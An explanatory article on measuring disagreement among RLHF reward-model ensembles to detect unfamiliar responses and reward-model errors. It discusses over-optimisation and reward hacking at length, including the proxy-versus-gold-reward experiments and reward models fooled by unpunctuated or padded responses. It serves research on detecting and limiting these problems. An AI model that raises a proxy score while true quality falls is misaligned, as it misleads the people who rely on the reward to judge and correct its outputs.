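# Disagreement among reward models as a sign of uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback

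## Why do reward models fail on unfamiliar responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its output. People cannot grade every response that training produces, so developers collect a limited set of judgements and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the rest. Its errors become more likely as training pushes the language model towards responses unlike the ones that people judged. One proposed warning sign is disagreement among several reward models trained for the same task, measured by how much their scores for a response differ. Judging whether this disagreement tracks real error first requires knowing how a single reward model goes wrong.

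### From comparisons to scores

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual method in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example responses to get the starting policy, which is the model that writes the responses. They then sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which of the two is better, and fit the reward model to these judgments. Finally, they train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

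*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) released 64,832 comparisons, all between summaries of Reddit posts. Its reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$.

A comparison contains no number, only a choice. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the bridge. It sets the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

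$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to each choice people made. When the scores differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 if people chose the higher-scoring response and 2.13 if they chose the lower-scoring one.

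This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The loss also covers only the pairs in the dataset, so scores for any other responses are extrapolations.

### Optimising against the score

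The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection: sample n responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. To compute the KL divergence, take the ratio of each response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the current policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies match. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. Best-of-n also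 has a KL divergence, which is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Developers still train language models against a learned score. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, optimises the score of an openly available reward model, adjusted only by a penalty on long responses.

Both procedures move responses away from those in the comparison data. If the starting policy produces a certain kind of response only once in 10,000 samples, such responses contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the reward model could give them nearly any score. A score that is too low does no harm because the policy continues to avoid these responses, but if the score is too high, reinforcement learning makes them common. Optimisation therefore favours responses whose scores are too high, and these errors occur where the comparison data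 are sparsest. Inputs unlike a model's training data are called out-of-distribution.

Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy does not fully fix this problem. Ackermann and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, the reward model that best fits the starting policy's responses is generally not the one that best fits the current policy's responses. Their argument assumes that the network cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems safe. As a remedy, they refitted the reward model with extra weight on the comparisons most probable under the current policy. In one summarisation test, their method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%. However, the method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy, and that change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%.

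*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guarantee that a reward model will score the optimised policy's responses correctly. The held-out pairs come from the same distribution as the training data, but optimisation changes the distribution of the policy's responses.

### When the score rises and quality falls

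Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, means raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. It is easiest to see in tasks that have a true score, such as Atari games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an Atari example in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score rose while the actual game score fell sharply.

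Language tasks have no built-in score, as games do, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) created one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its output as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards, which required no human labelling however strange the responses became.

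The proxy's score kept rising. The gold reward rose with it at first, peaked, and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty). For best-of-n the peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold reward fell off more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Single prompts are messier than the averages, but some show the pattern plainly: to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", and the best of 100, with a far higher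 proxy score, described a tornado.

Some shortfall is unavoidable with any noisy measure. Let the proxy equal the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Responses with a proxy score of $s$ then have an expected gold reward of

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so the gold reward should have risen too. It fell, so either the noise has a different distribution or something other than noise is involved. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the comparison data, the proxy will keep giving higher scores to longer answers even at lengths where they are no longer better. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately.

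In their runs, the KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold reward at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues note more generally that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. It also discourages changes to the policy that would be real improvements.

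More data makes it safe to optimize further against a reward model, but the gains are small. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward reached grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. In the paper's theory, the useful KL divergence grows as $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 units.

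Using a gold reward model in place of human judges leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. But the rise and fall also occurs without that simplification. Stiennon and colleagues had already found it with human judges, who liked the summaries more after light optimisation and less after heavy optimisation. It also appears with a newer kind of reward, where a language model checks each response against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions this way and had a stronger judge grade it on a separate set of questions every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same responses climbed to 72%.

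### A reward model under distribution shift

In all these experiments, the optimiser selects the unfamiliar responses. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, instead changed the inputs directly, without an optimiser. They used one publicly available reward model and the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, which the model had been trained on. They made the prompts, the responses, or both unfamiliar by machine-translating them into French, Spanish and German.

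They measured accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is the share of pairs the reward model ranks in the right order, and calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. To calculate calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A lower error means better calibration.

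| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Reward model accuracy fell by more than six points on unfamiliar responses and by about two on unfamiliar prompts. Calibration worsened with translated responses and improved slightly with translated prompts. This difference matters for RLHF because training changes the responses but not the prompts.

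LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, gradually raising the probability of a change. With mild scrambling, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell sharply too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. The translations behaved like text with about 15% of its words changed, which is in the overconfident range. If a policy drifts gradually during training, its responses probably pass through that range first, where the reward model's confidence overstates its accuracy.

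The study covers one reward model and one task. It does not claim that scrambled words resemble any real shift, and at high levels of scrambling the original human preference may no longer apply. A policy under optimisation writes summaries that score well, rather than summaries translated or garbled at random. The losses in the table therefore show the effect of unfamiliarity without any selection for the reward model's errors, and such selection should make the losses worse.

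### Two kinds of uncertainty

One reason a reward model can be uncertain is that it lacks knowledge. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it. For example, a reward model trained only on English summaries has little basis for ranking two French ones, and adding French comparisons would help. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, attributes epistemic uncertainty to the finite dataset, since even a large one is only a sample of the vast range of possible text.

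Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty in the labels themselves. Researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with one another only 73% of the time when comparing summaries, even though they had defined the task themselves. One reader may prefer the shorter summary and another the more complete one. More comparisons would help a reward model predict how readers split, but would not remove the disagreement.

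A Bradley-Terry probability near 50% may mean that people are evenly divided between two responses, or that the reward model lacks the information to predict which one they prefer. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) separates these cases by training several reward models that each predict a spread of scores. The spread represents the variety in people's preferences, and disagreement among the models represents their lack of knowledge.

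### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong scores and bad responses

Epistemic uncertainty is not the same as error, and discussions of warning signals often confuse three things a signal might detect. An *unfamiliar input* is a prompt and response unlike the comparison data, whatever their quality. A *wrong score* differs from the true reward or, since only differences between scores matter, puts a pair of responses in the wrong order. A *bad response* is one that people would rate low, whatever score it gets.

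Unfamiliar responses, wrong scores and bad responses do not always occur together. The translated prompts in LeVine's study were unfamiliar, yet the reward model ranked the English responses to them almost as well as before. On familiar English text, it still put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, though some of those labels must be doubtful. A rambling summary with a low score is a bad response with a correct score, so no warning is needed. A policy that improves on its starting point will sometimes write a response that is unfamiliar because it is better than anything in the data.

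Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found leading reward models that gave high scores to responses with no punctuation, or with random text in the middle. They argue that out-of-distribution responses are likely to be poor because they stray from the expert responses in the data. This is plausible as a tendency under heavy optimisation, but it remains an empirical claim. The claim that uncertainty indicates error is also empirical. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the reward's error.

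Unfamiliar inputs, wrong scores and bad responses also require different tests. Testing whether a signal detects unfamiliar inputs requires only two sets of text known to differ. Testing for wrong scores requires true rewards to compare with the reward model's scores, while testing for bad responses requires only the true rewards. LeVine and colleagues tried a simple detector based on the size of the two raw scores in a pair. Given one English pair and one with translated responses, it identified the translated pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result doesn't show whether the reward model ranked the flagged pairs in the wrong order.

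## How is disagreement computed, and why might it reveal ignorance?

LeVine and colleagues' detector used the raw scores of a single reward model. Measuring disagreement requires several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble. Developers hope the members will give similar scores where the comparison data are enough to determine how good a response is, and different scores where they aren't. To measure disagreement, developers train the members, put their scores on a common scale, compute the standard deviation of the scores for each response, and compare it with the standard deviations for ordinary responses.

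### Training members that differ

Two reward models trained on the same data, from the same starting weights and in the same order, would be identical, so something in their training must differ for them to disagree. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish data uncertainty from procedural uncertainty. Data uncertainty arises because a different sample of data would have produced a different model. Procedural uncertainty comes from random choices during training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, and it remains even with unlimited data.

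Changing the random seed varies only the training procedure. Reward models usually start from one pretrained network, so the seed changes little beyond the order of the comparisons and the initial weights of the new output layer. In controlled experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, the seeds of the two reward models set the data order. Changing the seed during pretraining has a much larger effect. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, with seeds that set both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text, and then fine-tuned each copy five times. Reward models that share one pretrained network form a fine-tune ensemble, while those built on separately pretrained networks form a pretrain ensemble.

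Developers can also train each member on different data. The simplest way is to split the comparisons into disjoint sets, but if three members share 60,000 comparisons, each learns from only 20,000 and will probably be less accurate. Bootstrapping instead gives each member 60,000 random draws from the comparisons, with repeats allowed, so each sees about 63% of the distinct comparisons. The spread of scores then measures how much a score depends on the particular comparisons in the dataset. It does not measure what would change with other annotators, instructions or kinds of prompt, because all the members' data comes from the same collection.

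An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seed leaves out the effect of the training data. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), a study of models that predict the energy of groups of atoms, explains that when members share a training set, their variance reflects only the training procedure. Averaged over possible datasets, this variance cannot exceed the variance that the procedure and the data produce together.

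### From scores to a warning

For $K$ reward models with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and mean score $\bar r$, disagreement is the sample standard deviation:

$$U(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

Some researchers divide by $K$ instead of $K-1$. This shrinks every value by the same factor, so it doesn't change how responses rank by disagreement.

If the scores of two reward models differ by $d$, each lies $|d|/2$ from their mean, the squared deviations add up to $d^2/2$, and the standard deviation is $|d|/\sqrt{2}$. Ranking responses by disagreement is therefore the same as ranking them by the absolute difference between the two scores.

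The scores need a common scale before disagreement is computed. A gap of 2 points is small if a member's scores usually range from −10 to 10, but large if they range from −1 to 1. Bukharin and colleagues therefore normalise each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, do the same using a set of responses held out from training, optimisation and final evaluation. They caution that replacing scores with ranks does not by itself make them comparable across models.

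The last step is to decide how much disagreement is unusual. Bukharin and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of the uncertainty over responses from the starting policy. They then convert the uncertainty of each new response to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above that mean, and treat the response as out-of-distribution when its z-score exceeds 1.96.

Suppose that three reward models score two responses, and that disagreement on the starting policy's responses has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

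| | Scores | Mean score | Disagreement | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 | −1.0 |
| Response B | 2.4, −0.3, 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.37 | 5.4 |

For response B, the deviations from the mean are 1.5, −1.2 and −0.3. Their squares sum to 3.78, half of that is 1.89, and the square root is about 1.37. The cut-off is 0.3 + 1.96 × 0.2 ≈ 0.69, so only response B triggers a warning. The two mean scores are almost the same, but a developer with only the reward model that gave 1.2 and 2.4 would have picked response B without hesitation.

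The number 1.96 comes from the standard normal distribution, where 2.5% of values lie above it. Disagreement cannot fall below zero and has a longer tail on the high side, so more than 2.5% of ordinary responses will exceed the cut-off. If the members' scores were normally distributed with the same spread on every response, about 4% of responses would exceed it with three members and nearly 5% with two. Bukharin and colleagues applied the cut-off to one reward model's score minus a multiple, typically greater than 1, of the other's, rather than to the plain standard deviation, because they were looking for responses that the second model scored very low.

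A standard deviation from three numbers is a rough estimate. In the same idealised case, its random error is about half its average size with three members, a third with five and a quarter with ten. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, show the harm this error can do in a simulation with known rewards. They updated a policy using noisy reward estimates and restricted the update where the estimated variance was high. The policy ended up worse than its starting point in 0.8% of trials with exact variances, and in 3.4% when the variances were ignored. Estimating the variances from five members gave 2.3%, but estimating them from three gave 5.2%, which is worse than ignoring them.

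### The offset problem

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, so each reward model can learn its own constant for each prompt. This is harmless with a single reward model, but it can invalidate comparisons between the scores of several models.

Suppose the third reward model in the example adds 3 points to its score for every response to this prompt. Its preferences and probabilities do not change, but response A's scores become 1.2, 1.0 and 4.1, and its disagreement rises from 0.10 to 1.73. Response A's z-score is now about 7, higher than response B's was, although the models agree about response A as closely as before.

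Normalising each reward model over the whole dataset does not solve this. It subtracts one number per model, and the offsets vary by prompt. A reward model that adds 3 on one prompt and subtracts 3 on another has an unchanged overall mean, so normalisation leaves both offsets in place. Afrin and Shihab show how they enter the signal. Let $b_k$ be the offset of member $k$ on a prompt and $e_k$ the rest of its error on a particular response, with bars for averages over the members. The expected squared disagreement, in the version that divides by $K$, is

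$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big(b_k-\bar b\big)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{Var}\big(e_k-\bar e\big).$$

Only the part with $e_k$ concerns the response. The part with $b_k$ is the same for every response to the prompt, good or bad.

Offsets can also hide real disagreement. Suppose one reward model scores every response to a prompt 1 point higher than another model does, except for one response that both score the same. The measured disagreement on that response is zero, even though the models differ by 1 point on the gap between it and every alternative.

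One remedy is to remove the freedom during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty proportional to the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, $\eta\,(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other. Scores of 5 and 3 incur a penalty of $64\eta$, whereas 1 and −1 express the same preference and incur none. Every member then centres its scores on zero. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked by practitioners, because without it the standard deviations can be large merely because the members' offsets differ. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which responses to compare, includes the penalty for the same purpose. However, the penalty acts only on prompts in the training data, so a member's offset on an unfamiliar prompt may still drift.

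The other remedy is to measure disagreement about differences between scores. Each member scores the response being evaluated and a reference response to the same prompt, such as one from the starting policy. Disagreement is the standard deviation, across members, of the difference between these two scores. Any constant that a member adds to all its scores for a prompt cancels, whether or not the prompt is familiar. Disagreement about the reference response now also contributes to the signal, but averaging over several reference responses would reduce this effect. Neither remedy is necessary when a reward model learns from ratings of single responses, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, because such ratings fix the level of the scores as well as the differences between them.

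### Ten scores for the same answer

Banerjee and colleagues show how large offsets can be. They gave ten reward scores to each response in four parts of RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. In their opening example, the ten scores varied widely for a response that correctly named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster as the creators of Superman.

Across the four test sets, the median variance of the ten models' scores for the better response ran from 3.81 to 5.14, a standard deviation of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 20. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) concluded that this disagreement reflected real differences in what the models had learned, not just constant offsets in their scores. If the models had differed only by a constant, the difference between the scores for the better and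 worse responses would have been the same for all ten, and it was not.

Showing that offsets don't explain all the disagreement doesn't establish how much of it reflects real differences. The October 2026 revision of Banerjee and colleagues' research gives the variances of both the scores and the differences, which can be used to estimate how much offsets contribute. Suppose each score is the sum of an offset, common to both responses, and an independent part with the same variance for each response. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the offset and doubles the variance of the independent part. The variance specific to each response is therefore half the variance of the difference, and the rest of the score's variance comes from the offset.

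| Test set | Variance of scores, median (mean) | Variance of differences, median (mean) | Share that offsets could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 (4.22) | 1.38 (2.37) | 72% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 (4.95) | 0.24 (0.80) | 92% |
| Safety | 5.14 (5.56) | 0.85 (1.56) | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.44 (4.71) | 0.01 (0.09) | 99% |

The last column uses the means and relies on the assumption of equal variances. Still, the pattern is hard to explain without large offsets. If the ten models had scored each response independently, the differences would have varied about twice as much as the scores. On the reasoning questions, they varied about fifty times less. The raw variance would have been a poor warning sign there, because it came almost entirely from arbitrary offsets.

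Much of this is probably due to how Banerjee and colleagues built the ensemble. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, a talk about the experiment, Gopalan said the team had trained ten reward models "completely independently", but according to the paper's appendix, they are ten output layers on one network. The team first trained a single reward model from Gemma-2B, a small open language model. They then froze the network, added nine more output layers, and trained all ten layers, which have 20,480 weights in total, for half a pass through about 50,000 comparisons.

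Each output layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal summary of a prompt and response. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on how the summaries of two responses to a prompt differ. Anything the summaries share cancels out, so the loss never adjusts the weights that act on it. Those weights stay close to their random starting values, which differ between output layers and leave a lasting offset between the layers' scores.

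The measurement is therefore weak evidence about separately trained reward models. Those models would also have offsets, but their internal summaries would differ too, so they could rank responses differently more often.

### The case for reading disagreement as ignorance

Once the offsets are gone, if two reward models differ by $d$ on a response, at least one of them is wrong by $d/2$ or more, because the true reward cannot be less than $d/2$ away from both scores. For example, two of the scores for response B were 2.4 and −0.3, which are 2.7 apart, so at least one of those two models is off by 1.35 or more.

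This argument holds however the models were trained, but it requires their scores and the true reward to be on the same scale. It also doesn't identify which model is wrong, so the score of 2.4 might be the accurate one. Identical scores don't rule out error, because both models could make the same mistake, however large.

If several reward models fit the comparison data about equally well but give very different scores to a new response, the data do not determine that response's score. Researchers have used this reasoning for decades to decide which examples are worth labelling. Afrin and Shihab trace it to query by committee, a 1992 method that trains several models on the same labelled data and selects for labelling the examples on which they disagree most, since any new label there will contradict some of the models.

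Bayesian statistics makes this idea more quantitative. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible network weights and updates it on the data. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives high probability to every set of weights that explains the comparisons well. The standard deviation of a response's score over the posterior directly measures how uncertain the score remains given the data. Computing the posterior of a large network is not feasible, so a deep ensemble replaces it with a few networks trained from different random starts, each treated as one draw from the posterior.

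The quality of this substitute depends on whether the members disagree where data are lacking. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls variety among members an intuitive way to represent a model's uncertainty, but adds that the members have to behave differently when the outcome is uncertain. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because a member's scores outside the comparison data are a by-product of its architecture, starting weights and optimiser. Members that share these may extrapolate in the same way.

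Developers can encourage disagreement among the members of an ensemble. *RewardUQ* trains an ensemble of small output networks and penalizes each network for moving its weights away from their random starting point. The networks converge where there are enough comparisons to outweigh the penalty, but where there are few, they stay near their different starting points and their scores differ.

A deeper objection is that much of the intuition about ensembles comes from models too small to memorise their training data, whereas neural networks are large enough to do so. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studies linear models on random features, a simplified stand-in for large networks that can be analysed exactly, and finds that the variance of such ensembles differs from the established statistical notions of uncertainty. The posterior is therefore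 best taken as an analogy for what an ensemble does. The analogy is a reason to test disagreement as a signal, but it doesn't guarantee that the signal will work.

### A case where the mathematics is exact

In one setting, disagreement and lack of data correspond exactly. *RewardUQ* includes a reward model that takes a list of features $z$ from a pretrained network and scores it with a single list of weights, $r=\theta^\top z$. The weights start with a normal distribution centred on zero. After training, a standard approximation gives them another normal distribution, centred on the best-fitting weights, with covariance $H^{-1}$, where

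$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top .$$

The sum runs over the comparisons, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the starting distribution pulls the weights towards zero. The factor $w_i$ is largest when the model considers the two responses equally good. Many reward models drawn from this distribution would give a response scores with a standard deviation of

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

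For example, suppose the features are a response's length and whether it is in French, $\lambda=1$, and every $w_i$ is 1, as *RewardUQ* assumes to save computation. Suppose also that there are 99 comparisons, each between two responses that differ by one unit of length, and that none compares French with English. $H$ is then a diagonal matrix with entries 100 for length and 1 for French. An English response of length 2 has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{4/100}=0.2$, while a French response of the same length has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{4/100+1}$, or about 1.02. The French response's uncertainty is about five times as large because the comparisons contain no information about the effect of French.

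The offset problem appears here as well. Suppose we add a third feature that equals 1 for every response, representing anything that two responses to one prompt share. The responses in a comparison never differ in this feature, so its entry in $H$ is 1. The uncertainty of the English response rises from 0.2 to 1.02, and that of the French response rises to 1.43. The French response's uncertainty was five times the English one's, but is now only 40% higher. Using the difference between two responses' features in place of $z$ restores the contrast, because the shared feature cancels. Relative to the English response of length 2, the French response has an uncertainty of 1, and an English response of length 3 has an uncertainty of 0.1.

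With every $w_i$ equal to 1, $H$ does not depend on people's choices, so reversing every preference in the dataset would leave each response's uncertainty unchanged. The formula measures how far a response's features lie from the contrasts that the comparisons covered, which is unfamiliarity in a strict sense. It reflects real error only to the extent that a weighted sum of these features can express what people want. If people like longer answers up to a point and dislike them beyond it, a model that is linear in length will be wrong about long answers however many comparisons it has, even though each additional comparison makes it more certain.

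### Errors that every member makes

For a single response, there is an exact account of what disagreement leaves out. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* uses an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. Writing $r^*$ for the true reward,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k-r^*)^2=(\bar r-r^*)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)^2 .$$

The left side is the average squared error of the members. The right side is the squared error of their mean plus the squared disagreement (computed by dividing by $K$). The members' average squared error is therefore at least as large as the squared disagreement, but the error of their mean can take any value, whatever the disagreement.

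Suppose the true reward of response B is 0. The members' average squared error is then 2.07, of which disagreement accounts for 1.26 and the squared error of their mean score for 0.81. Now suppose the true reward of response A, which all three members scored at about 1.1, is −1. Its average squared error is 4.42, and disagreement accounts for less than 0.01 of that. Response A therefore has more than twice the error of response B, even though only B, with a z-score of 5.4, gave a warning.

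How often this happens depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) gives a formula by Ueda and Nakano for members that are statistically alike. The expected squared error of their mean is

$$\text{label noise}+\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Var}+\frac{K-1}{K}\mathrm{Cov},$$

where bias is the average error that all members have in common, Var is the variance of one member's score and Cov is the covariance between two members. The expected squared disagreement, with division by $K-1$, is Var − Cov. Bias does not enter it, and covariance pulls the two quantities in opposite directions. More covariance makes the mean less accurate and the members more alike.

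Consider five members without bias, each with an error variance of 1, and vary only the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between members' errors | Error variance of the mean | Typical disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 1.1 |

The ensemble with three times the disagreement has less than a third of the error variance, so a developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would pick the worse one. Adding members does not help either, because at a correlation of 0.9, averaging a hundred reward models reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones.

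Optimisation makes the errors that members share more harmful. Afrin and Shihab consider best-of-n selection by the ensemble's mean score. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from any offset, where $v$ is the error variance of the mean. For the best of 16 responses, that limit is 1.25 when the correlation between members' errors is 0.1 and 2.26 when it is 0.9, though the actual excess may be smaller. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between members, so the excess comes mostly from the errors they share.

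Ensemble members can share an error even when the data are good. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on an artificial problem with one input and one output. In one region, the true curve oscillated rapidly and the data had almost no noise. Regularisation, which favours simple solutions, had kept the networks from learning the oscillations, so they missed the curve in similar ways. The ensemble therefore underestimated its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The networks also overestimated the noise in the labels, because their estimates included their own error. A reward model that is too simple for people's preferences could fail in the same way, and its developers might conclude that the annotators were inconsistent.

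Afrin and Shihab prove that no formula can recover the shared error from the scores alone. If every reward model scores a padded answer 1 point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if the answer really were 1 point better and the models were right. Anything computed from the scores, including the disagreement, is therefore also the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors behave.

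Errors in the outside information complicate any test of the signal. If a gold reward model's scores contain independent noise, the noise shifts every member's apparent error by the same amount, and Afrin and Shihab show that it is indistinguishable from an error that all members share. The members' disagreement does not change, so the signal appears to miss errors that the members never made. They propose checking against two sources of truth whose errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge. The noise in either source then does not affect the covariance between the members' apparent errors under the two sources.

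## Does disagreement detect unfamiliar situations in continuous control?

In simulated robots and video games, disagreement can be checked against the truth, because the simulator computes the true score and the true result of every action. Supporters of disagreement as a signal for language models cite one paper from this field in particular, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020). It trained several policies to copy an expert and used their disagreement to steer another policy back when it strayed from the situations the expert had demonstrated.

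### How copied policies drift

The method addresses a weakness of behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from an expert's recorded actions. Cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the current state, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the last few frames of a game. The training data contain only states that the expert reached. If a cloned driving policy steers slightly too far left, it reaches a state that isn't in the data. It has no example of how to recover, so its next mistake will probably be larger.

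Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's error rate on the expert's states and $T$ the number of steps in an episode. If mistakes never led to unfamiliar states, the expected number of wrong actions per episode would be $\varepsilon T$. Because they do, the best general guarantee for cloning is an upper bound of $\varepsilon T^2$. With 500 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the first formula gives 0.05 wrong actions and the second gives 25.

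### Turning disagreement into a cost

Brantley and colleagues trained five cloned policies, each on a bootstrap sample of the demonstrations. They measured disagreement about an action $a$ in a state $s$ by the variance of the probabilities that the $E$ members give to that action:

$$C(s,a)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(\pi_i(a\mid s)-\bar\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2 .$$

In a state the expert often visited, the five members might assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.95 to the expert's action, which have a variance of 0.0008. In a state the expert never reached, they might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 to an action, which have a variance of 0.09, more than a hundred times as large.

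Brantley and colleagues then clipped this cost to −1 if the variance is at or below the 98th percentile of the variances on the demonstrations, and to +1 if it is higher. As the policy acts in the environment, training alternates between a reinforcement learning update that lowers the clipped cost and a cloning update that pulls the policy's actions towards the expert's. The expert provides no further labels, and the ensemble stays fixed throughout.

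Without clipping, every step would add to the total cost, because the raw variance is never negative, and a policy may learn to lower that total by ending the game early. The cloning updates matter because a policy can behave badly even where disagreement is low. Brantley and colleagues give the example of a chain of states with a reward at the far end. The demonstrator nearly always moves forward, but at one state steps back 10% of the time. A policy that always steps back there will loop between two states and never reach the reward. Every state and action in the loop appears in the demonstrations, so with enough data the ensemble members' predictions for them agree and the cost stays low.

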